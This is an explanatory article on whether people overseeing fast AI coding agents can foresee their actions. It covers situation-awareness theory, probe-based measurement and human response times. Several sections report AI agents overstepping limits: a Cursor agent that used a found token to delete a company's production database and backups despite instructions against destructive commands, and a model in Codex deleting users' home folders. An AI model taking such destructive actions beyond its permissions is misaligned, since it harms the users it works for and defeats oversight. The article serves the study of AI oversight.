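# Can human overseers project the future behavior of fast-acting AI systems?

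## What does it mean to project an AI system's behavior?

Situation awareness, a term from human factors research (the study of how people work with machines), means knowing what is going on in a changing situation well enough to act on it. Mica Endsley gave the term its first formal definition in 1988, and researchers have since applied it to pilots, air traffic controllers, nuclear plant operators and anesthetists. The phrase is older, and American fighter crews reportedly used it after Korea and Vietnam for what decided a dogfight, which was largely seeing the opponent's present move and anticipating the next one a fraction of a second before the opponent did the same.

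Endsley calls that last part, anticipating what comes next, "projection." It has become a practical problem for people who supervise AI. Companies now let AI systems edit files and run commands on live machines while a person watches. To step in before harm is done, that person needs some idea of what the system will do next.

### Agents and their overseers

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, without a person directing each one. It works in a loop in which a language model produces a step, a tool carries it out, and the result feeds into the choice of the next step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) represents such a system as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the harness, the software around the model that supplies its memory, tools, credentials and approval gates. E is the environment in which actions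 take effect, and U is the user or institution that delegates the authority. Projecting an agent's behavior requires considering all four, because a different harness or set of permissions can change what the agent does even if the model stays the same.

Coding agents are the most familiar kind. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes them as reading and writing files and running shell commands on the user's machine, with the user's privileges. The agent chooses which files to work on when the user gives it a task.

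The overseer is the person whose job is to watch an agent, judge its actions and stop or correct it. Often this is the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out how much this requires of one person, who wants the task finished but must also grant permissions, check the agent's accuracy and foresee the consequences of its steps.

### Three levels of awareness

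Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts for work with AI, has three levels. At level 1, a person perceives the relevant things in the surroundings, within some limits of space and time. Level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future".

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to clean up old files on a company server. The agent lists the folders with their dates, finds one that nobody has modified in fourteen months, and prepares a command to delete it. But a billing program reads customer records from that folder every night. Reading a file does not change its modification date, so the folder looks abandoned.

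At level 1, the overseer perceives the folder's name, its date and the delete command on the screen. An overseer who has looked away fails at this level, as does one whose screen shows only "cleaning up files".

Comprehension, level 2, is understanding what these things mean together. The agent judges what is "old" by modification date. That date doesn't show whether a program still reads the folder, and the billing program does. The command also deletes permanently, bypassing the trash. Little of this is on the screen, so the overseer has to supply it from a mental model, the knowledge of how the server and the agent work that comes from experience.

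Level 3 is projection. The overseer predicts that the agent will run the command next, that tonight's billing run will then have nothing to read, and that customers will get no invoices until somebody restores a backup, if one exists.

An error at a lower level of situation awareness usually causes errors at the levels above it, so limits on human attention also affect people's ability to project future behavior. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) presented attention and working memory as critical limits on how people acquire and interpret information. Experience helps people overcome these limits to some degree. A developer who once lost a folder in the same way may recognize the pattern and expect the damage almost at once, while a novice would have to work it out step by step.

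The third level, projection, has to cover more with agents than it did with older automation. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that projection used to concern well-specified next steps, whereas an agent revises its course as results come in, and its priorities can shift too. After the first deletion, the cleaning agent might stop, or it might move on to a second disk because the first yielded too little space. The overseer then has to project a course of action that does not fully exist yet. This is a theoretical argument, and the paper lists how to measure such projection among the open questions.

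### Action, effect and failure

"Predicting what the agent will do" can mean predicting three different things. The first is the agent's next action, such as whether it will run the delete command, ask first, or keep looking. The second is the effect of that action on the world, here the failed billing run. The third is the conditions under which the agent will fail. The cleaning agent fails when a folder's age is not a reliable sign that it is unused.

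An overseer can be right about the agent's action and wrong about its effect, or the reverse, because predicting the action takes familiarity with the agent, while predicting the effect takes familiarity with the server. Someone who has watched the agent for months may never have heard of the billing program.

In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted some users' files while running in Codex, the company's coding tool. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that this most commonly happened when users had given the model full access without a sandbox (an isolated area that confines what a program can touch). The model tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, then deleted the home folder by mistake. An overseer who expected the model to do something routine with a temporary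 directory would have been roughly right about the action but badly wrong about its effect.

Overseers can also understand what an action would lead to but fail to predict that the system will take it. Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's production database, despite instructions prohibiting destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. People at the company presumably understood what losing the database would mean, but the instructions gave them reason to think the agent would not delete it.

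Knowing how a system can fail is also different from predicting its actions. A developer might correctly predict twenty harmless deletions in a row without realizing that the twenty-first folder is in use. Another developer might know that the agent cannot tell an unmodified folder from an unused one. That developer might be unable to say when the agent will reach a folder that is unmodified but still in use, and would still know to keep it off shared drives. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, relay a list of questions that users should be able to ask a transparent system. The list includes "When does the system fail or succeed?" as a separate item from why the system took one action instead of another. The National Academies committee likewise named an AI system's ability to do its task and its projected actions as two separate things for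 people to be aware of.

An agent can also plan its actions without predicting their effects. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) defines foresight as anticipating how the environment will evolve, as distinct from generating plans. The study gave agents access to a world model, a simulator they could consult before acting. Many tended not to call it even where it improved their foresight, and this tendency was stronger in larger or more capable models. An agent's plan could therefore list every deletion in the right order without being based on any estimate of what the deletions would break. An overseer who reads such a plan learns the agent's next actions but has to work out their effects alone.

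### What each mode of oversight demands

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks call for it. How much they need to project the system's behavior depends on when they get involved.

In one arrangement, the agent pauses before each action and shows an approval prompt (a request that the user allow or refuse that action). The developer sees the delete command before it runs, so the developer does not have to guess the next action, and the agent's speed hardly matters while it waits. But the developer still has to project the action's effect, and sometimes the agent's later actions too. For example, moving the folder to a temporary location looks harmless unless the overseer foresees that the agent will empty that location two steps later. The projection horizon, which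 is how far ahead an expectation has to be right in seconds or agent steps, can therefore extend well past the action on the prompt.

Watching with the power to stop is much more demanding, because the agent does not wait and the delete command may appear on the screen only as it runs. To prevent the deletion, the overseer has to expect it and know enough about its effect to think it worth stopping. Practitioners call this being "on the loop". The National Academies committee wrote that where AI operates very fast or on large volumes of data, there is no expectation that people can monitor or intervene before errors occur, though they may be able to switch the automation off or change its behavior in an outer control loop.

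Reviewing work that an agent has already done requires no projection. A developer who checks before nightfall can restore the folder if the agent moved it into quarantine, but can only find out what happened if the agent deleted it permanently and no backup exists. Reviewers must also decide whether the agent should get the next batch and under what limits, which requires judging where it will fail. Gaube and colleagues describe this sort of longer-term oversight, which often uses data from days or weeks of operation to prevent future harm. People can also oversee an agent before it starts, by setting limits on what it may access.

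*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, argues that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them. It recommends a mixture of approval checkpoints, monitoring and batch review. If that is right, overseers will monitor some of the actions they now approve, and will no longer see those actions in advance.

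A stop button does not make up for an overseer's inability to project what a system will do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems, and a button literally meets that requirement. But Zhu and Cai count it as an error to treat "an available takeover button as proof of effective control". The button helps overseers carry out a decision to intervene faster, but it doesn't help them reach that decision sooner. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, includes cases where users cannot tell what an agent plans to do next and cases where they regain control only after consequential actions have begun or finished.

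### The argument from speed

The case for caring about projection in particular is short.

1. A fast agent can complete a harmful action, and pass the point where anyone can undo it, before a person who reacts to the first visible sign can stop it.
2. A person who does stop it in time must therefore have foreseen the action, or at least the danger.
3. So oversight by watching and stopping is only as good as the overseer's projection.

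The first premise is about the time budget, the interval between the first visible sign of a harmful action and the point when it can no longer be undone. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* reports that the deletion in the Cursor incident took nine seconds. Whether that is short depends on how long people need to notice, understand and respond, and on what was visible beforehand. The premise therefore depends on how measured human response times compare with the speed of agents, and on how much of what agents do cannot be undone. It does not apply to actions that are easy to reverse.

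The second premise has exceptions. An overseer who stops the agent every few seconds for no reason will prevent some harm without foreseeing anything, but the agent will get little work done. Stopping it only at the right moments requires foresight. A forced pause or a limit set beforehand also gives the overseer more time. The premise therefore depends on evidence about approval prompts and agent interfaces. Foresight matters less if people really scrutinize what a prompt shows them, or if interfaces show trouble early enough. The premise is fairly uncontroversial among theorists. Lou and colleagues observe that theories of operational control implicitly rely on level 3, since effective control requires some ability to anticipate the system.

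The phrase "only as good as" in the third line sets an upper limit on oversight but doesn't guarantee that oversight will reach it. Saghafian and colleagues hold that an overseer needs both sufficient knowledge of the system and the power to intervene, so a developer who foresees the deletion perfectly but lacks the rights to halt the agent can't prevent it. Where the limit lies is an empirical question that depends on how well people predict automated systems, whether long hours of watching a reliable system weaken that ability, and whether seeing the agent's plans restores it.

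The third line can also become true by definition. If the only evidence that an overseer failed to foresee the deletion is that the overseer failed to stop it, then poor projection can be used to explain every failure of oversight after the fact but not to predict any. Critics have long made this complaint about situation awareness in general. To answer it, researchers need to test foresight before the outcome is known, for instance by interrupting people in the middle of the task and asking what they expect to happen next.

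## How can an overseer's foresight be measured?

The simplest way to find out what people expect is to interrupt them and ask. In the late 1980s Endsley turned this into a formal test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Many later measures either adapt SAGAT or try to avoid its main drawback, having to stop the task. Scoring the answers is harder than collecting them, because questions about the next half minute, unlike questions about the present, have no true answer yet when the experimenter asks them.

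### Stopping the task

In SAGAT, a freeze-probe method, the experimenter stops a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks the person about the present and future situation. Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995) includes Endsley's instructions for running one. Analysts first work out what the job requires people to know, usually by interviewing experts, and write a bank of questions covering all three levels of situation awareness. Participants practice on three to five stops. In the real trials, the simulation freezes at random moments after the first few minutes, and participants answer questions drawn at random from the bank. They should guess if unsure, and blank answers count as wrong. The randomness keeps them from preparing for particular questions. If they knew the questions would be about fuel, they would watch the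 fuel gauge more and everything else less.

For most questions, the simulator records the true value at the moment of the freeze, and an answer counts as correct if it falls within a set tolerance, such as 10 miles per hour for groundspeed. The simulator may have no true value for questions about what things mean or what will happen next. Endsley's solution is to have an experienced observer, who can see everything, judge the correct answer.

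A correct answer at level 3 can therefore mean one that matches an expert's forecast or one that matches what happens once the simulation resumes. These will nearly always agree about the fuel level in a tank, but they may differ for an AI agent, because we don't know whether experts can forecast its behavior at all. The actual outcome is the better standard for AI agents, although it is noisier because a sound forecast can turn out wrong through bad luck.

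The wording of the question matters just as much, because predictions are much harder to mark when the question doesn't name both an event and a deadline. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) used a standard laboratory task in which people do several cockpit-like jobs at once. After each trial, participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six at each level, from a bank of 91. A level 1 question might ask whether a pump is on, a level 2 question whether the fuel in a tank is rising or falling, and a level 3 question whether it will drop below the tank's lower limit within the next 30 seconds. Anyone with a record of the tank can mark the level 3 answer. *Will You Be Aware?* (2025), which studied people giving chest compressions in augmented reality, left projection questions out as "often vague and difficult to validate". Participants instead said what they planned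 to do, which tests decisions more than expectations.

### Asking while the task runs

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues introduced in 1995, leaves the task running and the displays on. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) explains that the operator gets an alert that a question is waiting, accepts it when the workload allows, and answers. The score is the time taken to give a correct answer. The rationale is that people don't need to hold everything in their heads if they know where to look.

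An experimenter using SPAM might ask an air traffic controller which of two aircraft will reach a waypoint first. As with SAGAT, the experimenter needs an answer key. Response time then distinguishes a controller who already knew the answer from one who had to work it out from the screen. This makes SPAM attractive for studying fast AI systems, where a correct expectation is of little use if it comes too late.

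A weakness of this method is that people can put a question off until things calm down, so the scores come mostly from calm moments. If an overseer postpones a question because an agent has started doing something strange, there will be no data from the moment when foresight matters most. Response times also rise and fall with workload, so a slow answer may come from somebody who is aware but busy.

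### Asking people to rate themselves

Self-ratings are easy to collect and don't interrupt the task. The most popular, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), is a questionnaire that people fill in after the task. It asks about the demands on their attention, how much attention they had to spare, and how well they understood the situation. None of its questions concern a particular event, so its answers can't be right or wrong at level 3. Other questionnaires have people rate themselves at each of the three levels, but those ratings also go unchecked.

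People can't report what they failed to notice, and the evidence for self-ratings is correspondingly poor. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of reviews in the journal *Human Factors*, found that most studies comparing SART with probes reported no significant correlation. SART scores did correlate with workload, and self-rated awareness in general correlated with confidence. Success also affects the ratings, because people who did well tend to think they were aware. In one study, participants answered probes and rated their confidence in each answer. Their SART scores correlated positively with their confidence and negatively with their accuracy.

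This is worrying because studies of AI agents often rely on such ratings. In *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 16 developers supervised several coding agents at once, with and without a dashboard that showed each agent's progress. With the dashboard, they completed 63% more tickets per minute and reported better awareness, but not a significantly better sense of control. The developers rated their own awareness on a scale, so the study can't show whether they became any better at predicting what an agent would do next. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people judging an agent's finished work could become more confident without becoming more accurate.

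### Physiological signals

Researchers would like to measure awareness continuously from bodily signals, without having to question people. The most common method is eye tracking, which records where people look and so measures perception at best. Moens and colleagues report that only four of ten studies comparing eye movements with SAGAT or a variant found a significant correlation.

Brain signals may do better. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (*Ergonomics*, 2025), Festa, Kim and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity with EEG in 29 people and blood oxygen in the brain with infrared light (fNIRS) in 24, with 18 people in both groups. The participants did the same kind of juggling task at three levels of difficulty, and also spent a period only monitoring it. An EEG index of engagement predicted their SAGAT scores, even after the researchers accounted for workload,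 difficulty and performance. The fNIRS signal did not correlate with SAGAT. People scored roughly half as well when monitoring as when doing the task, and EEG distinguished the two conditions with 76% accuracy. Endsley is one of the study's authors.

A body signal can't be scored as right or wrong at level 3 by itself. Researchers validate it against probe scores, so the validation depends on the answer key used to score the probes. The signal also doesn't show what a person expects to happen. An EEG index might show that a developer has stopped paying attention to an agent, which would be useful to know, but not whether the developer expects the agent to delete a folder.

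### How far to trust the scores

The figures most favorable to SAGAT come from a 2021 meta-analysis in *Human Factors* by Endsley, the technique's inventor. Endsley measured sensitivity, the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted. Sensitivity was 94% for SAGAT, 64% for SPAM, and 73% for other real-time probes. SPAM harmed performance or increased workload in 6 of the 15 studies that checked for these effects, while SAGAT did neither in any of the 11 that checked.

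According to Moens and colleagues, the 94% covers only the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended. Across all 152 studies, the figure was 85.5%. The excluded studies had, for example, frozen the task only once or twice, or combined all the answers into one score. Excluding them was reasonable, but the 85.5% seems safer to compare with SPAM's 64%, and it is still much higher. A more basic problem is that sensitivity scores assume the theory is correct. If theory wrongly predicts a difference between two displays, a measure that correctly finds none is scored as less sensitive.

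Moens and colleagues also note that all the evidence they found for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's reviews. They think this is less of a concern because those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers. Their own work drew on 14 systematic reviews, which together covered over 477 studies and 38 measuring tools, and found little evidence on the validity or reliability of most of the tools. They recommend SAGAT as current best practice, though there is little evidence for its reliability. In one study of nursing students, the internal consistency of its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

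People with higher awareness scores tend to perform somewhat better. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis in *Ergonomics* of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. Bakdash (2021) and five co-authors pooled 678 effects from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26, which means that awareness scores account for about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual effects could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60. Bakdash and colleagues concluded that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

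Foresight could be necessary for good oversight even if the correlation is weak, because an overseer who foresees a problem may still fail to stop the agent, and an overseer who foresees nothing may have an agent that happens to be harmless. But the correlation gives no reason to assume that a tool that raises probe scores will also prevent accidents. Both averages also cover situation awareness as a whole, so the correlation for projection alone could be higher or lower.

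### Disputes about the concept

Some critics think there is nothing to measure. In the opening commentary of Garland and Endsley's volume, Charles Billings agreed with the psychologist John Flach that situation awareness is an abstraction in researchers' minds, and that using it to explain a human error is circular. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel later called it a folk model, a familiar label that renames a failure without explaining it.

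This is a good objection to accident reports. It applies much less to a probe, which records a forecast before the outcome is known, and researchers can score that forecast without using the term "situation awareness". Billings also accepted that researchers can evaluate what an operator knows about particular features of a situation, even though they can't measure an abstraction.

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and others object to the focus on one person because they think awareness belongs to the whole system of people, tools and displays. A control room crew may handle an emergency well even though no member knows everything, and blanking the screens for a freeze probe removes part of the system the crew relies on for its awareness. They are probably right about crews. But a single overseer with a stop button still has to get the relevant information in time, wherever else in the system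 it is stored. Moens and colleagues found that many articles stress the awareness of whole systems, but few describe a specific way to measure it.

Part of the idea is easy to test, though. Experimenters could ask overseers the same questions with the screen on and off, and the difference would show how much their foresight depends on the display. They could also test software that watches the agent on the overseer's behalf. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with eight language models in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* In one test, a model read the record of a real coding session up to a certain point and had to pick out the decision that the user ought to check. The correct answers came from what the user later objected to. This measures the monitor's judgment, but not whether a person reading its warnings would foresee any more.

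The remaining objection is that freezing the task and blanking the screen tests memory. In Endsley's earlier experiments, people could answer questions for five or six minutes into a freeze without their memory of the situation decaying, and the later meta-analysis found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory. Endsley also tested whether freezes change how people behave. Six former fighter pilots flew 90 simulated missions. In a third of the missions they knew there would be no freeze, in another third they expected a possible freeze that never came, and in the rest the simulation froze for two minutes. Neither their kills nor their losses differed significantly between the conditions.

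With only six pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The pilots were also busy flying, whereas somebody who just watches an agent has far less to do. Expecting to be questioned might be what keeps that person alert, in which case the test would overstate how much overseers normally foresee. The questions may also work as reminders, a concern that Moens and colleagues consider unresolved.

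### A freeze-probe test for someone overseeing a coding agent

No published study appears to have used freeze probes on people overseeing language-model agents, but researchers have used them on people who work with robots. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) paused a simulation five times per task and asked 66 participants about the robots' present and future. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) hid the screen twice from each of 31 people supervising a swarm and gave them the SART questionnaire afterwards. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) whited out participants' headsets and paused the robot at three set points.

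The closest studies of language models measure something other than how well people predict an agent's next steps. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested how quickly and accurately eight people could find information about an agent's past actions in the record of its run. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, scored ten developers on how well they could explain a coding agent's work afterwards. One developer passed most of the software tests but couldn't explain the solution, and another explained it well but passed few tests. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) asked participants to predict how a chatbot would score on various behavioral traits, and those who saw only the chatbot's replies got worse at predicting. But a chatbot's general manner is much easier to score than the next five steps of an agent with access to a server.

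A proper test would not be hard to build. It could use the earlier example of an agent that cleans up old files on a company server, where the billing program still reads a folder that looks abandoned. The experimenter sets up a copy of the server, so nothing real can break, and a developer watches the agent work. After eight minutes, the software pauses the agent between two steps, saves the state of the server, and hides the screen. The developer then answers five questions, giving a probability for each of the three about the future. The agent then resumes, with the developer unable to stop it, and the experimenter gets the correct answers from the log of the resumed run.

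| Question | Level | Answer key | Developer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which disk is the agent working on? | 1 | First disk | First disk |
| How does the agent decide that a folder is old? | 2 | By its modification date | By its modification date |
| Will the agent delete a folder within its next five steps? | 3 | Yes | 90% likely |
| Will the agent move on to the second disk before it finishes? | 3 | Yes | 70% likely |
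| Will tonight's billing run fail because of a deletion in this session? | 3 | Yes | 10% likely |

To get the last answer, the experimenter starts the billing program on the copied server once the agent has finished.

The Brier score, a standard way of grading probability forecasts, is the average squared distance between the stated probabilities and what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

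Here *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The developer's three answers contribute 0.01, 0.09 and 0.81, which average to a score of 0.30, worse than always saying 50%. Marking the answers as right or wrong would have given this developer two out of three.

Suppose a second developer knows the agent less well but knows the billing program, and answers 60%, 50% and 70%, for a score of 0.17. The first developer is the better judge of what the agent will do (0.05 on the two questions about actions, against 0.21) but a very poor judge of what it will break. Averaging all three answers hides this difference, so the experimenter should report actions and effects separately. Three answers are also far too few to compare people or displays. Endsley suggests collecting 30 to 60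 answers to each question for every design tested. At three freezes per session, that would take ten to twenty sessions even if the question were asked at every freeze.

Language-model agents pose a problem that fuel tanks don't, because the same agent may do different things from the same starting point. But the experimenter has a saved copy of the server and can let the agent continue from it many times. Suppose it moves on to the second disk in 12 of 20 continuations, or 60%. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of

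$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is the overseer's error. The second is 0.24 when *q* is 60%, and no overseer can average below that, however well they know the agent. A developer who says 90% would score an excellent 0.01 in most single runs but average 0.33, while one who says 60% would average 0.24. Repeated continuations therefore let the experimenter distinguish poor foresight from an agent that is hard to predict. Few flight simulator studies could do this, since a human pilot can't fly the same minute twenty times without learning from it.

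The test would still be imperfect, because the developer could get the idea that a deletion might affect billing from the last question, when it may never have occurred to them while watching. Adding questions about other accidents that don't happen would weaken the hint but not remove it. The test also covers only dangers that its writer thought of, and it doesn't measure whether a developer who expects trouble would step in.

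Random freezes would seldom fall close to the dangerous moment. If the overseer has only nine seconds in a thirty-minute session to catch a harmful command, three random freezes have about a 1.5% chance of landing in that window. The experimenter would have to plant a hazard and place some freezes just before it. Endsley warns that participants soon notice when freezes follow particular events, so the experimenter would also need to hide these planned freezes among random ones.

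The most serious omission is how quickly an overseer can foresee a problem, because the freeze stops the agent along with the screen. SAGAT allows up to two minutes for the answers. A developer who takes forty seconds to work out that the billing run will fail therefore gets full marks for foresight, even though the deletion in the Cursor incident took nine seconds.

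## How much time does a fast system leave its overseer?

A developer who needs forty seconds to understand a nine-second deletion can stop it only if something made them suspicious at least 31 seconds before it began. More generally, an overseer can prevent harm only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < B + L$$

The left side is the overseer's response time. *B* is the time budget, counted from the first visible sign of the harmful action. *L* is the lead time, which is how long before that sign the overseer starts to respond because they expect trouble. An overseer with no foresight has a lead time of zero.

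The formula adds up four stages that overlap in practice, so it slightly overstates their total. More lead time also makes an overseer's expectation less reliable, because the agent has more chances to do something else. Still, the formula shows what to measure, which is how fast people respond and how much time they have to do so.

### How quickly people respond

People respond fastest when they don't have to work anything out. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,469 people press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 0.231 seconds on average, or 0.213 after correction for equipment delays. The participants knew what would appear and how to respond, so this is a lower limit for noticing and acting, and it includes no time for understanding or deciding.

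Drivers who take over from an automated car are more like overseers. They may have been reading or watching a film when the car alerts them, and they have to make sense of the road before they steer. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that these averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. In 1,143 recorded takeovers in real cars, the averages for the four manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

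The 19.79 seconds comes from an experiment that gave drivers a sixty-second countdown, so it doesn't show that anyone needed that long. In another experiment, people who only had to brake at a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device, when they had experienced a takeover before, and when the alert was a sound or a vibration instead of just a light.

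Some drivers also typically take much longer than average to take over, and Liang and colleagues warn that a system designed around the mean will leave some drivers too little time. EE World describes a study by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers in no particular danger took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take control.

Drivers can also take the wheel faster than they can understand the traffic around them. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people clips of highway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a map and marked which were faster or slower than their own. Their placement of the cars stopped improving once clips lasted 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Drivers must know how fast the other cars are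 moving to project where they will be next, so this is some evidence that projection takes longer than perception.

The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) tested 97 drivers in simulators and found that a quick takeover can be a misleading sign of readiness. Participants using mobile phones often took over quickly but kept using them, and may not have understood what the road required of them. Others needed more than the ten seconds that international rules give drivers of cars with automated lane keeping. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one experiment in which drivers reacted most safely with seven seconds of warning, and another in which their awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds.

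These drivers were all sitting in the car, whereas someone checking on a coding agent is more like the remote operator of a driverless vehicle, who joins partway through and sees only what the screen shows. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) cites field trials in which semi-autonomous vehicles requested help from a remote operator. Operators took about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, and 162 seconds when it could not identify the problem. These figures are a rough guide at best, because reading a terminal is a different task from assessing a vehicle's surroundings. But they suggest that finding the cause of a problem can take far longer than all the other stages together.

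### Two versions of one deletion

In the earlier example, the cleaning agent is about to delete the billing program's folder. In one version, the folder is permanently deleted two seconds after the command appears on the screen. In the other, the agent moves the folder to a holding area that empties ten minutes later.

Suppose the developer needs half a second to notice the command, 29 seconds to understand it (the remote operators' better figure), five seconds to decide, and half a second to press stop, for a total of 35 seconds. The five seconds is a guess, but the results don't depend much on it.

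| Overseer | Response time | Two-second budget | Ten-minute budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses stop at every delete command | 1 second | In time | In time |
| Watches, and sees what the problem is | 35 seconds | 33 seconds too late | In time |
| Watches, but has to find the cause | 168 seconds | 166 seconds too late | In time |
| Looks at the screen every 15 minutes | 34.5 seconds after looking | Too late | In time 63% of the time |

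With two seconds, an overseer can stop a deletion in time only by reacting without thinking, which means blocking every harmless deletion too. An overseer who stops to think needs at least 33 seconds of lead time. If the agent takes a step every five seconds, the developer must see the danger about seven steps ahead, perhaps before the agent has opened the folder.

A developer who knows about the billing program can get that lead time more easily by deciding in advance to stop the agent if it ever tries to delete that folder. Acting then takes one second, because the developer has already understood the problem and decided what to do. But this works only if the developer keeps watching and thought of that folder beforehand.

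When an overseer has ten minutes to act, noticing the problem in time matters much more than thinking quickly. Even the developer who must find the cause has seven minutes to spare. But a developer who checks the screen every 15 minutes will miss the deadline more than a third of the time, even if they need only half a minute once they see it.

Liang and colleagues found that drivers took over better when the time budget exceeded what they were likely to need, but worse when it was unnecessarily long. One reason is that drivers can mistake a very early warning for a false alarm. The researchers propose setting the budget to the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to hold a deletion for as long as its particular overseer is likely to need, which depends on how often the overseer checks.

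### Too little time for one action

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database to an agent in Cursor in April 2026. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) when, as Chandler reports, it ran into a credential mismatch. Techyes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* (2026) relays the rest from the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent found an access token and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. The volume held both the live data and the recent backups. Some of these details come from the agent's later explanation, so they deserve some caution. One press report listed in the AI Incident Database describes the deletion as a single call to Railway's interface.

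The data eventually came back, so the time budget for saving it was much longer than nine seconds, though the company could hardly have known that at the time. But nobody could undo the interruption to the business, which lasted 30 hours according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Most harmful actions probably have several deadlines, and the overseer's time budget depends on which harm they are trying to prevent.

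By the estimate above, an overseer at PocketOS would have needed 26 seconds of lead time in addition to the nine. A credential problem in a test environment gives little sign that the live database is about to be deleted, so even an attentive developer probably would not have predicted it. But the conditions for the deletion existed before the agent started work. The token could delete live data, and the backups were on the same volume as the data they were supposed to protect. Crane says the company hadn't realized that the token allowed this access, but someone could have checked its permissions beforehand, without time pressure.

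The Patriot air defense system shows that more time may not help either. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

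A minute is longer than any average takeover time in the driving studies. But the crew's screen wrongly showed a missile, and they had no good way to discover the error. The Tornado did not respond to the battery's electronic identity check, and the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see who was flying where in the wider area.

The crew could hardly have foreseen this error within the minute they had, but the people who designed and deployed the system had a much better chance. The criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they had to cover such missiles from all over the world, and friendly aircraft were certain to descend toward nearby bases. The inquiry also noted that the crew's training had focused on recognizing threats and had covered false alarms too little. Ten days after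 the error, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. By then everyone involved knew that the system could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later described the system's operation as largely automatic and said operators were trained to trust the software.

### Too many actions to check

An overseer can fall behind a fast system even when each action alone leaves plenty of time to check it. An agent that takes a step every five seconds takes 720 steps an hour, and each additional step is another chance for an error. If a developer needs ten seconds to check each step, an hour of the agent's work takes two hours to check. A developer who reads every step in order is ten minutes behind after twenty minutes and half an hour behind after an hour. The ten-minute holding area would therefore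 stop protecting the billing folder after about twenty minutes, even if the developer read constantly.

The developer can skip steps, of course, but has to predict which ones are safe to skip.

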